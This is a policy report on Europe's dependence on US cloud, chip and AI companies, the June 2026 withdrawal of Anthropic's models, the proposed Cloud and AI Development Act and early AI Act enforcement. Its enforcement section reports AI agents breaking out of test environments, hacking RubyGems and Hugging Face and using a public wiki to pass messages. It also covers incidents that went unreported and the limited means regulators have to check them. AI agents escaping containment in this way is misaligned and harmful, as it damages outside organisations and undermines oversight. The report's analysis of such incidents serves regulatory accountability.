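The gap is wider for the specialised machines that train AI models. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified was in the United States, and 15% was in China. Epoch's data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain. JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Germany and one of Europe's most powerful, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

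The best figures are for cloud services, which let customers rent computing power and software over the internet. According to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), European providers more than tripled their revenue in Europe between 2017 and 2024. But the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, so their share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed about there since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 70% of the market. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each.

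American developers also lead in models. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The count depends on what its compilers consider notable, but the European Commission also expects American dominance to continue, with China catching up.

*Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, puts Europe's reliance on foreign countries at over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure. Dependence is often given as a single figure like this, which doesn't show how differently the loss of a supplier would affect cloud, chips and models.

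| Layer | Main suppliers | If supply stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designers and a Taiwanese manufacturer | Installed chips would keep working, but customers could not easily add or replace any |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Customers could lose running services, and perhaps access to their data, until they moved |
| Models on the developer's servers | American developers | Products built on the model would stop working unless they could switch to another |
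| Models that users can download | American, Chinese and European developers | Existing copies would keep working without updates |

### Public bodies as customers

Governments depend on the same companies. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined 1,588 cloud services used by the Dutch central government and found that more than half came from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The European Commission gives other examples, including the Finnish State Treasury, which uses Oracle and Microsoft, and a German tender specifically for Amazon cloud services.

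The EU institutions are customers too. The Commission's research centre has run an internal AI service that offers staff open models on its own computers and OpenAI models in a commercial cloud. The Commission also uses Microsoft 365 for office work. In March 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor found that this use broke the privacy rules for EU institutions. It closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission and Microsoft had made changes. Buying from companies whose models it supervises could make the Commission more cautious as a regulator, but a large customer can also demand better terms.

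Leaving a cloud provider is expensive. To move housing records out of a database that works only in Microsoft's cloud, a city would have to convert the data, rewrite the programs that use them, retrain its staff and perhaps pay a fee for taking the data out. Generous discounts may also lead new customers to start with the largest providers. Britain's communications regulator found that start-ups could receive up to $100,000 in free credit from Amazon, $150,000 from Microsoft and $200,000 from Google over two years.

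But public bodies could replace some of these services. According to the European Commission, businesses in the EU mainly use the cloud for email, office software, storage, databases and computing power. European providers cover most of the basic infrastructure well, though American companies dominate office software. Amazon and Microsoft each offer more than 200 services, compared with about 80 at the French providers OVHcloud and Scaleway, but few customers use that many. So part of the dependence comes from habit and the convenience of a single supplier.

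Relying on an American company also exposes customers to American law. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities with a valid legal order can require companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data, including data stored in Europe. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities.

American policy can also interrupt a service. After the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he lost access to his Microsoft email account, according to press reports in May 2025. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. The Commission cites the case as evidence of this risk.

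### The withdrawal of June 2026

The clearest example involving an AI model began on 12 June 2026. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week but had tightly limited access to Mythos, the more capable model, because of fears about cyber attacks.

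Anthropic said the order arrived on Friday afternoon without specifying the national security concerns. It called the matter a "misunderstanding" but took both models offline the same day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that Anthropic disabled the models worldwide, although the order covered only foreign nationals. A company that doesn't know each user's nationality would have had few other ways to comply quickly.

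European customers had been able to use Fable for only a few days, so they had little time to build products on it. The order named two models, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models or switch to a competitor's. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the economic damage in Europe.

Before the order, Anthropic had given about 200 organisations a preview of Mythos, which had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Some of them, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept their access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, though it is unclear how much it had come to rely on the model.

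The Commission could do little except object. On 14 June it said that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Euronews called the episode a "wake-up call" in the headline of *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026). The US government then lifted the controls, and Anthropic planned to restore Fable from 1 July and Mythos soon afterwards (Mitchell, *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026).

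The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and the documented harm was limited. It matters mainly because it showed that a foreign government could remove a model from the European market within hours. The AI Act had no part in this. Anthropic had signed the Code, but signing it does not oblige a company to keep offering a model. The Commission can have a dangerous model recalled, but the Act does not let it order an American company to defy its own government. Running the model in a Frankfurt data centre would not have kept it available, because the order applied to the company wherever it ran the model.

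### Whether the AI rules deepened the dependence

The AI Act cannot have created Europe's dependence on American cloud companies, because European providers lost about half of their market share between 2017 and 2022, before the Act was law. Synergy Research Group's figures end before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so they don't show whether the rules have since increased that dependence.

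A comparison with other regions also suggests that the Act is not the main cause of this dependence. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were the three largest cloud providers in the United States, Europe, Asia outside China and the rest of the world in 2024, according to Synergy figures cited by the European Commission. Most of these places had no law like the AI Act. In China, Alibaba leads and foreign companies have to work through Chinese partners. Regulation can therefore reduce dependence on American companies, but China did this by restricting foreign companies, which the AI Act does not do.

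The Act could still have added to the dependence, for example by imposing costs that large companies bear more easily, tying public services to one supplier, or leaving regulators reliant on a supplier's knowledge.

The argument about costs is the easiest to test. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The setup cost would be 10% to 17% of annual revenue for a start-up earning €2 million a year, but negligible for Microsoft. The start-up may also lose sales, even after paying for compliance, if customers trust a large company more to comply.

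The Commission makes a similar argument about cloud computing in its impact assessment, which explains that the largest providers can spread compliance costs over much more revenue. This is useful evidence because the Commission itself proposes the rules. But the passage is about cloud requirements that differ between countries, such as security certificates that a provider has to obtain again in each one. The AI Act is one regulation for the whole EU, which is probably better for a small company than 27 national AI laws would have been.

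The Act also makes several allowances for small companies. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. The start-up with €2 million in turnover could therefore be fined at most €60,000. The lower maximum reduces the risk from a mistake, but not the cost of the quality management system.

Most European companies also build on models trained by other developers, and the heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall on those developers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. A separate computing threshold further limits the strictest duties to a small number of developers.

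Compliance is unlikely to be the largest barrier for a developer that does cross the threshold. If it spent €100 million on computing power and €3 million on safety staff, outside testers and reports, removing all the rules would cut the combined cost by about 3%. The developer would still have to raise the €100 million and find the chips. The cost argument is stronger for small makers of high-risk systems, but their main duties do not start until December 2027. So far, the Act can have affected them only through preparation and expected future costs.

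The second route, through public services, is plausible but has less evidence behind it. A hospital that buys an AI system will need documents and technical help from the supplier to meet its own duties. It may have to repeat some of this work if it changes supplier, which gives it another reason to stay. But data formats, fees and trained staff already tied hospitals and city governments to cloud providers before the Act existed. Another EU law, the Data Act, makes switching easier by giving cloud customers a right to switch and abolishing switching charges from January 2027.

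Cloud computing provides some evidence for the third route. The French competition authority found that organisations lose technical skills when they outsource more of the work, which makes them less able to negotiate and choose. A regulator could have the same problem if only the companies understand their models, and the AI Office does rely partly on what they report. But the Act also entitles the Office to documents and test results, so it could either increase or reduce dependence.

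### What happened to markets after the GDPR

The GDPR, which began to apply in May 2018, offers a better test of the cost argument because researchers could compare markets before and after it. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies they used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, the sites' use of these companies fell by 15% for visitors from the EU.

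Websites were more likely to drop smaller vendors. Concentration in their market rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative to their competitors. This could happen without either company becoming more popular, because a website that wants to reduce its legal risk can keep Google, which it considers safe or indispensable, and remove three small advertising companies.

The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. Strict rules favoured large companies where enforcement seemed most likely, but much of the initial reaction was temporary. In a separate study of more than 110,000 websites, Christian Peukert and colleagues found that Google lost less business than its competitors and gained market share.

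Janssen, Kesler and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave. The number of new apps fell by half in the following months. Some of the apps that left may have been useless or careless with data, so their disappearance was not entirely a loss. But fewer new apps meant fewer chances for a small developer to compete with the largest companies.

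More recent work suggests a lasting disadvantage for European companies. Using data from a large cloud provider, Demirer and colleagues (2024) estimated that the GDPR made data about 20% more expensive for these companies to use, and found that they stored 26% less of it than comparable American ones. Part of this reduction was the law's purpose, since it was meant to protect privacy, but it may still have left European companies with less data and less practice in using it when AI became more important.

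These studies give reason to worry about the AI Act, but they don't show that it has had the same effect. The GDPR applied to almost every company that handled personal data, while the Act mostly regulates particular uses and the largest models. The closest parallel would be a bank replacing a small AI supplier with Microsoft because it expects Microsoft to handle the legal work. Researchers could look for such changes once the high-risk rules apply.

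### Delayed products and the opposite complaint

Apple and Meta have both delayed AI products in Europe, which they would have had little reason to do if EU rules simply helped large American companies. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would delay several AI features in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The features reached iPhones there in the spring of 2025, several months after their American launch. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish data protection authority objected to its plans for training on users' posts, and launched a limited version in March 2025.

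These delays are evidence that EU rules can hurt large companies too. But the AI Act didn't cause them, and companies may blame the regulator for a delay partly to put pressure on it. The delays also left Europeans without the products for a time, and didn't necessarily lead them to use European ones instead.

The opposite complaint is that regulation has held back European developers, leaving customers to buy from American companies. Mario Draghi's calls to pause parts of the Act and simplify the GDPR fit this view, as do some studies of the GDPR. On this account, the rules deepen dependence because they are too strict for European companies, even if no company had undue influence over the rules. Companies that want lighter rules can therefore agree with campaigners who want stricter ones that the current rules help Big Tech.

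Differences in capital and scale appear to explain more. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. OVHcloud invested €361 million in its whole financial year, according to the European Commission. Over the past five years, 58% of global investment in data centres went to the United States. American providers also had an early advantage from government contracts, such as the CIA's $600 million cloud contract with Amazon in 2013.

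European providers also sell mostly in their home countries. OVHcloud earns 48% of its revenue in France, and almost 90% of the customers of Aruba, Italy's leading provider, are Italian. This keeps them too small to spread the cost of new services over many customers. Electricity makes up 40% to 50% of a data centre's running costs, and industrial users in the EU paid about €0.19 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, roughly twice the American price. Connecting a new data centre to the grid can take seven to ten years in the busiest European locations.

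Some of these problems come from regulation, especially differing national rules and slow permits. But that regulation concerns buildings, electricity and public purchasing, so softening the AI Act would not solve them. Even Mistral, which had pressed for lighter rules on models, has warned that a shortage of data centres could hold back AI in Europe. The Commission favours explanations that its own proposed law could address, but its investment figures are hard to reconcile with the view that AI regulation is the main obstacle.

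Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet its competition authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the cloud infrastructure market. This suggests that a European country would not have escaped dependence on American cloud companies just by avoiding the AI Act. Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of privacy rules.

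### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order to Anthropic, the Commission published a Technological Sovereignty Package. It contains two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a revised Chips Act, as well as strategies on open-source software and on digitalisation and AI in energy. According to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), the headline figures include €120 billion for chips and €200 billion for data centres by 2036. These are mostly targets for investment the EU hopes to attract.

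The explanatory text of the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) states that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". This matters for judging the August 2026 warning because the Commission does not present the AI Act as a way to reduce dependence. Europe's continued dependence on American companies therefore does not show that the AI Act has failed at its own task.

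The new proposal would support research and create zones where data centres receive permits more quickly, with the aim of tripling the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. It would also grade cloud services on four "Union assurance levels", based on how well they protect customers from foreign access to data and from interruptions. Member states would assess which level different public activities need. Public buyers could also give credit for a service's contribution to the European economy when comparing offers.

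A common definition of a sovereign service could help customers, because American companies already sell "sovereign" clouds under their own definitions. Amazon has announced a €7.8 billion investment in one. The cloud's staff and data would be in the EU, but its parent company would still be American. Customers have no reliable way to tell how much protection this offers.

Greater independence might also cost less than its critics expect. One consultancy found that list prices for sovereign cloud services were 10% to 30% higher than those for ordinary ones. In tenders that the Commission saw in confidence, sovereign services ranged from 12% more expensive to 10% cheaper for the same level of service. These figures exclude the cost of switching from an existing supplier, which may be larger.

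The proposal is not yet law. The Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that MEPs said the law should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow. A week later, European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress.

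### Objections from both sides

Two days after the Parliament's report, researchers at the University of Amsterdam argued in a position paper that the proposal would not do enough. The university summarises the paper in *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026). The researchers noted that large American providers might meet many of the requirements at the two lower assurance levels. Only the highest levels would exclude providers from outside the EU, and the Commission estimates that about 10% of uses would need those levels.

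The researchers also object that the law could make it harder for a public body to choose a European supplier. Many public services would fall into the lowest level, and the researchers say authorities would then have less freedom to add their own requirements. For example, a city might want a European provider for its school software because it already uses Microsoft for everything else. If the software counts as low-risk, the city might not be allowed to require one.

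Kristina Irion, one of the researchers, developed this point in a report with Zuzanna Warso of Open Future, *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026). They argue that the plan is more likely to preserve the status quo. The plan treats dependence as a matter of information security and applies stricter requirements only where public order is at stake. But dependence can also cause economic problems without any security breach, such as when a school's supplier doubles its prices.

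The researchers also doubt that more data centres would make Europe more independent, since American companies could build or rent many of them. They want stronger protection for the environment and nearby residents, and question why data centres should come before other users of land, water and electricity. Tech Policy Press' *Does Europe Really Have a Plan for Tech Sovereignty* goes further and predicts that the package will strengthen foreign control of the European economy.

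Industry groups object for the opposite reason. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, said the proposal would lead to "fragmented discrimination" in 27 countries. It fears that governments will use the assessments to exclude foreign suppliers from public contracts, and perhaps later from contracts with banks and energy companies. Its members have an interest in keeping these customers, but the concern about 27 different interpretations is reasonable, because European providers would also struggle if the same service needed one level in France and another in Poland.

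Both sides are partly predicting how governments will use their discretion. If most countries assign almost everything to the lower levels, American providers will keep most of their public customers, as the Amsterdam researchers fear. If several large countries require the higher levels for health, tax and education, European providers could gain large, steady contracts like those that helped Amazon grow in the United States.

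## 2026: how the Code is applied and enforced

The AI Act could make public authorities more or less reliant on AI companies, depending largely on how the AI Office uses it. The Office could only advise companies until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By the end of November it had formally questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that got out of their test environments.

### The Signatory Taskforce

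Companies that signed the Code discuss how to apply it with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce. According to the European Commission, the signatories established the Taskforce and the Office chairs it. Bertuzzi reported in February that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had joined. Werner (2026) reports in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* that most other signatories also joined. Meta cannot be a member because it did not sign the Code.

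The Office published the list of members and the rules of procedure in a document called the Vademecum. According to Werner, the rules require the Office to convene the Taskforce at least once a year and allow it to hold more meetings on its own initiative or at the members' request. The Taskforce met four times in its first six months, on 30 January, 13 March, 27 March and 17 July 2026. The July meeting appears to be the latest with a public summary.

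The Taskforce is a forum for discussion and does not decide whether a company complies with the Act. But it may comment on guidance that the Office is preparing, and the Office can use it to tell members what it expects of them. Others can still comment on the guidance through separate, formal public consultations. The main difference is that Taskforce members can comment earlier. For example, if the Office wanted to explain how much access outside evaluators need to a model, Taskforce members could describe the practical problems in spring, while a university laboratory might first see the text in autumn, after the Office has settled on an approach.

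It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because the Office has promised only to register the meetings and publish high-level summaries that protect commercial secrets. CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, reports in *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* that the July meeting discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks. Under such a clause, if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model, a company may consider accepting more risk than it otherwise would, on the grounds that one more such model adds little danger. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful developer would set the standard for the rest.

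The Office told members they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This is some evidence that officials use the Taskforce to press companies as well as to listen to them. But the summary doesn't include what any company said, so readers can't tell whether the Office softened a stricter position. The Office also reviewed a copyright measure under which signatories must publish information about their web crawlers, and explained how data on the use of a released model can help a company check its earlier risk assessment.

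The Taskforce resembles a body under the disinformation code, but fact-checkers took part in that code alongside the platforms. Only current or future providers of general-purpose models can sign the AI Code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Taskforce may ask outsiders for their views, but they have no seats on it.

Civil society is represented on another body, the AI Act Advisory Forum, which first met on 19 June 2026, nearly five months after the Taskforce did. Its permanent members include the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, according to the European Commission. In November the Forum elected two co-chairs, one from the digital rights organisation CDT Europe and one from Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* (2026) says officials updated the members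 on enforcement before the members discussed AI companions or AI agents in small groups.

The Forum is more balanced than the Taskforce, but it advises on the whole AI Act, while Taskforce members discuss individual measures of the Code with the office that enforces them. So companies still seem to have the more useful channel, as they did when the experts were drafting the Code.

### The powers since August 2026

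Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the Omnibus did not affect the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) sets out the main powers, which are in four articles of the Act.

The Commission can first request documents and information (Article 91). If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then order the company to meet its duties or reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it (Article 93).

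The Commission can also impose fines (Article 101). A company with a worldwide annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, or 3% of turnover. The Commission can fine companies for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, and for refusing access to a model. This gives companies a financial reason to be truthful about things only they know, although the Commission still has to discover that an answer was false.

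Before ordering a company to act, the Commission normally opens a "structured dialogue", in which the company can propose commitments that the Commission can then make binding. In one sense this extends the co-stewardship that Oleart and Flores Moleón describe, because the company helps to write the remedy for its own failure. But unlike a company making a voluntary pledge, it negotiates under the threat of an order, and its commitments can become enforceable.

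### The first requests and the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of the most advanced models received additional questions about their duties on systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Afterwards, the Office expected companies to have their documents ready.

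Commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give to outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier, informal questions.

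The letters were titled "simple request for information". If a company ignores one, the Commission can send another formal request, and ignoring that can lead to a fine.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. According to a report that Cornelißen cites, the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the Office. This was a sensible way to save time, but penalties for misleading answers apply to formal requests, so a company in informal contact with the Office could explain itself at less legal risk.

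Over the following weeks, several incidents tested that informal relationship. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the public did.

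On 11 September researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software for programmers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has since acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. The reporting duty already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. On the day the evidence appeared, Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order", and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

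In October Virkkunen announced at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. Bertuzzi reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the same report, the Office sent the two companies formal requests after deciding that the documents they had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

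According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), the companies had to account to the Office for every instance in which a model had breached its containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, contributed some of the Office's questions.

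| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers take effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms an incident report from OpenAI |
| 11 September | The Commission publicly mentions the possibility of a recall |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting with Virkkunen |
| By 14 October | The AI Office sends requests about the incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic |
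| 23 November | The AI Office briefs the panel on its first enforcement actions |
| 27 November | The AI Office invites proposals on placing evaluators inside companies |

These steps suggest that the Office does not simply accept what companies choose to disclose. It found the voluntary documents inadequate and used its legal powers within about ten weeks of receiving them. The steps also fit Crum's prediction of a long exchange before any fine. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model, tested such a model under Article 92 or restricted one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, whom Soares quotes, called the requests a necessary first step but "not enough to enforce the AI Act".

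### Whether the Act covers models in testing

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Google and Anthropic have also reported incidents in which their models reached other organisations' systems during tests. Companies that endanger others in this way may fall outside the AI Act, because it generally does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is on the market.

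Without the exemption, a university group or a start-up might have to comply with the Act before it knew whether its idea worked. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. That definition fits a hospital's trial of a diagnostic tool better than it fits a model's accidental escape.

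The Commission takes a broad view of its powers. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. This makes some sense, because a company can hardly assess a model's dangers in time if it starts after release. Some press coverage took a similar view. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release.

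Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain. He told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models in testing. He sees the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. If a model hacks a hospital during a test and the company later sells the same model in Europe, the Commission has a good argument that the incident belonged in the company's risk assessment. If the company deletes the model instead, Europe has no product to recall. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin similarly notes that a provider can say it has shut down one model and moved to another.

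The exemption covers only work before release, so it also matters whether the model that escaped was already on sale. If a company tests a new version of a released model, or runs an old model and a new one together, the two sides could disagree about which activity the Act covers.

The Code may help here because its signatories' promises are clearer than the Act on what should happen during development. They include reassessing risks after serious incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Pandit suggests examining whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept the promises they made as signatories. But companies can leave the Code, so if the Commission's legal interpretation turns out to be wrong, public oversight of unreleased models will depend partly on their willingness to stay. This supports the concern about dependence better than most of the evidence in the August study.

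### What the AI Office can check for itself

How far the Office has to rely on a company differs a lot from one question to another.

| Question | What the Office can find out | What it needs from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Did the provider publish a summary of its training data? | Whether the summary exists and how detailed it is | Records showing that the summary is accurate |
| Can a released model help with a cyber attack? | How the public version performs in tests | A version with fewer safeguards, and earlier test results |
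| Could someone steal the model? | Very little | Security plans and records of past attacks |
| How do people misuse the model? | Cases that victims or researchers report | Data on how customers use it |
| Did a model escape during a test? | Traces on other organisations' systems | Internal logs and an incident report |

The RubyGems case shows the problem with the last row. Outside researchers could discover the attack because the agents had left OpenAI's systems. If the agents had only bypassed a safeguard inside the company, outsiders might not have noticed.

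Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, made a similar complaint about the July incident. He said the EU had learned about it from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A Euractiv headline indicates that OpenAI also notified the EU of the incident under the Act, so the Office had more than the blog post, though both came from the company.

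In its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission announced three ways for others to supply evidence: a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, a channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model, and a complaint tool for alleged breaches by AI systems that the Office supervises.

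These channels could reveal facts that a company left out of its reports. An engineer may know that managers ignored a test result, and a small business may find that a model's documentation is wrong. But the engineer risks their career by reporting this, and the small business may depend on the model's provider for its own product. The channels therefore work best for problems that someone has noticed and is willing to report.

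The EU also does some independent testing. According to Cornelißen, its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. ENISA had lost access to Mythos in June during the American export controls. Its tests can show what the models can do, but the Office could not use them to find out what had happened inside the companies.

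### The Office's staff and experts

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Experts wrote the Code's safety chapter with about 5 to 15 providers in mind. If its staff did nothing else, the unit would have between two and seven people per provider, while OpenAI and Google each employ thousands.

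A regulator doesn't need as many staff as the companies it supervises. Tax inspectors can't check every receipt, so they check a few and rely on penalties to deter cheating on the rest. The AI Office can similarly read the risk assessments carefully, ask for raw test results and evaluate only the models that worry it most.

Even this takes a lot of work. Suppose three people need 20 business days to test one model for one risk. Testing it for all four risks on the Code's mandatory list would take 240 person-days, slightly more than one person works in a year. Testing ten models once would occupy about 11 people for a year, nearly a third of the unit, and companies may release several new versions a year. The same staff also have to read reports, write guidance and prepare legal cases.

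The European Commission's October report on responsibility inside companies covers a related duty under the Code, which requires a provider to give the people who manage its risks enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The Office needs the same things to check their work. The Act helps it obtain information, but only the EU can provide the staff and the money. Benifei told Soares that the Office already had strong legal powers and needed political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them.

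The scientific panel adds 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June in their personal capacity. They can alert the Office to systemic risks and have already been useful in questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. But they advise the Office and do not replace permanent staff. In late November they were still defining the scope of their first projects on subjects such as cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems, as its lead scientific adviser.

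Outside contractors could do more of the testing. This would quickly add skills that the Office lacks, but it could also repeat a problem from the drafting of the Code, when consultants who helped to organise the work had business ties to the companies concerned. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for a developer or may want to. The Office would need to publish its contractors' interests and keep enough experts of its own to notice a bad test.

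Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point for the Act, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a parliamentary briefing. The delay mainly affects products such as hiring tools, which national authorities supervise, rather than the models that the Code covers.

### The dispute over the AI envoy

In 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the German company Siemens, as its first AI envoy. He also sits on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment to data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry. In June four organisations, including Transparency International EU and Corporate Europe Observatory, wrote to the Commission about possible conflicts of interest.

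The European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 10 September and asked the Commission to respond to the organisations. The organisations were still waiting for an answer that day, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said that Snabe owned millions of euros in AI company shares and that the appointment undoubtedly violated the Commission's ethics rules. That question is for the inquiry to examine, and opening an inquiry is not a finding against the Commission.

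The complaint is about industry influence in general, since the companies it names are not the American developers at the centre of the August warning. Siemens has its own interests in AI, and European manufacturers were among those that gained when the high-risk rules were postponed. The complaint does not identify a decision that Snabe changed, but a late reply makes it harder for the Commission to argue that it examined his interests properly before appointing him.

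### Proposals for more independent evidence

The Commission plans to build an EU evaluation capability that would assess advanced models itself, in support of the AI Office. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) says it should begin work in 2027 and should make assessments less dependent on providers' documents. The capability appears to be part of the Action Plan on cybersecurity and AI that the European Commission (2026) presented in July. ENISA and the Commission's research centre would also build a platform where hospitals, banks and energy companies could test AI systems in simulated environments before using them.

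This is the most direct remedy, since officials would no longer have to choose between believing a company's test and paying an outsider to repeat it. It is also expensive, because the Office would have to compete with AI companies for staff and thorough tests take a lot of computing power. If the Office rented that power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, it would depend on companies whose models it supervises, but it could avoid this by using public supercomputers.

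The EU AI Act Newsletter summarises a proposal to combine British technical expertise with the EU's legal powers. Within six days, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of Mythos's ability to carry out cyber attacks, but it relied on the developer's goodwill for access. The EU's AI Office can legally demand access but has less experience of testing. The proposal makes sense, though it would not settle whether the Office can examine a model that its developer doesn't intend to release in Europe.

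Another option is "embedded evaluation", which would place outside evaluators in the companies for long periods, with much the same access as employees to unreleased models, internal documents and staff. They might then learn about an escaped agent from the company's logs rather than a blog post. On 27 November the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked for proposals ahead of an online workshop in January 2027.

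The call shows that the Office still has much to decide, including who would qualify as an evaluator, what evaluators could publish, and when a company could black out or delay part of a report. It also suggests rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking certain other jobs. These safeguards matter because someone who works beside a company's staff for a year may begin to see its problems the way they do. But rotation removes people just as they have learned how the company works, and a waiting period may put off good candidates. Placing five evaluators in each of ten companies would take 50 people, more than the Office has in its entire evaluation unit.

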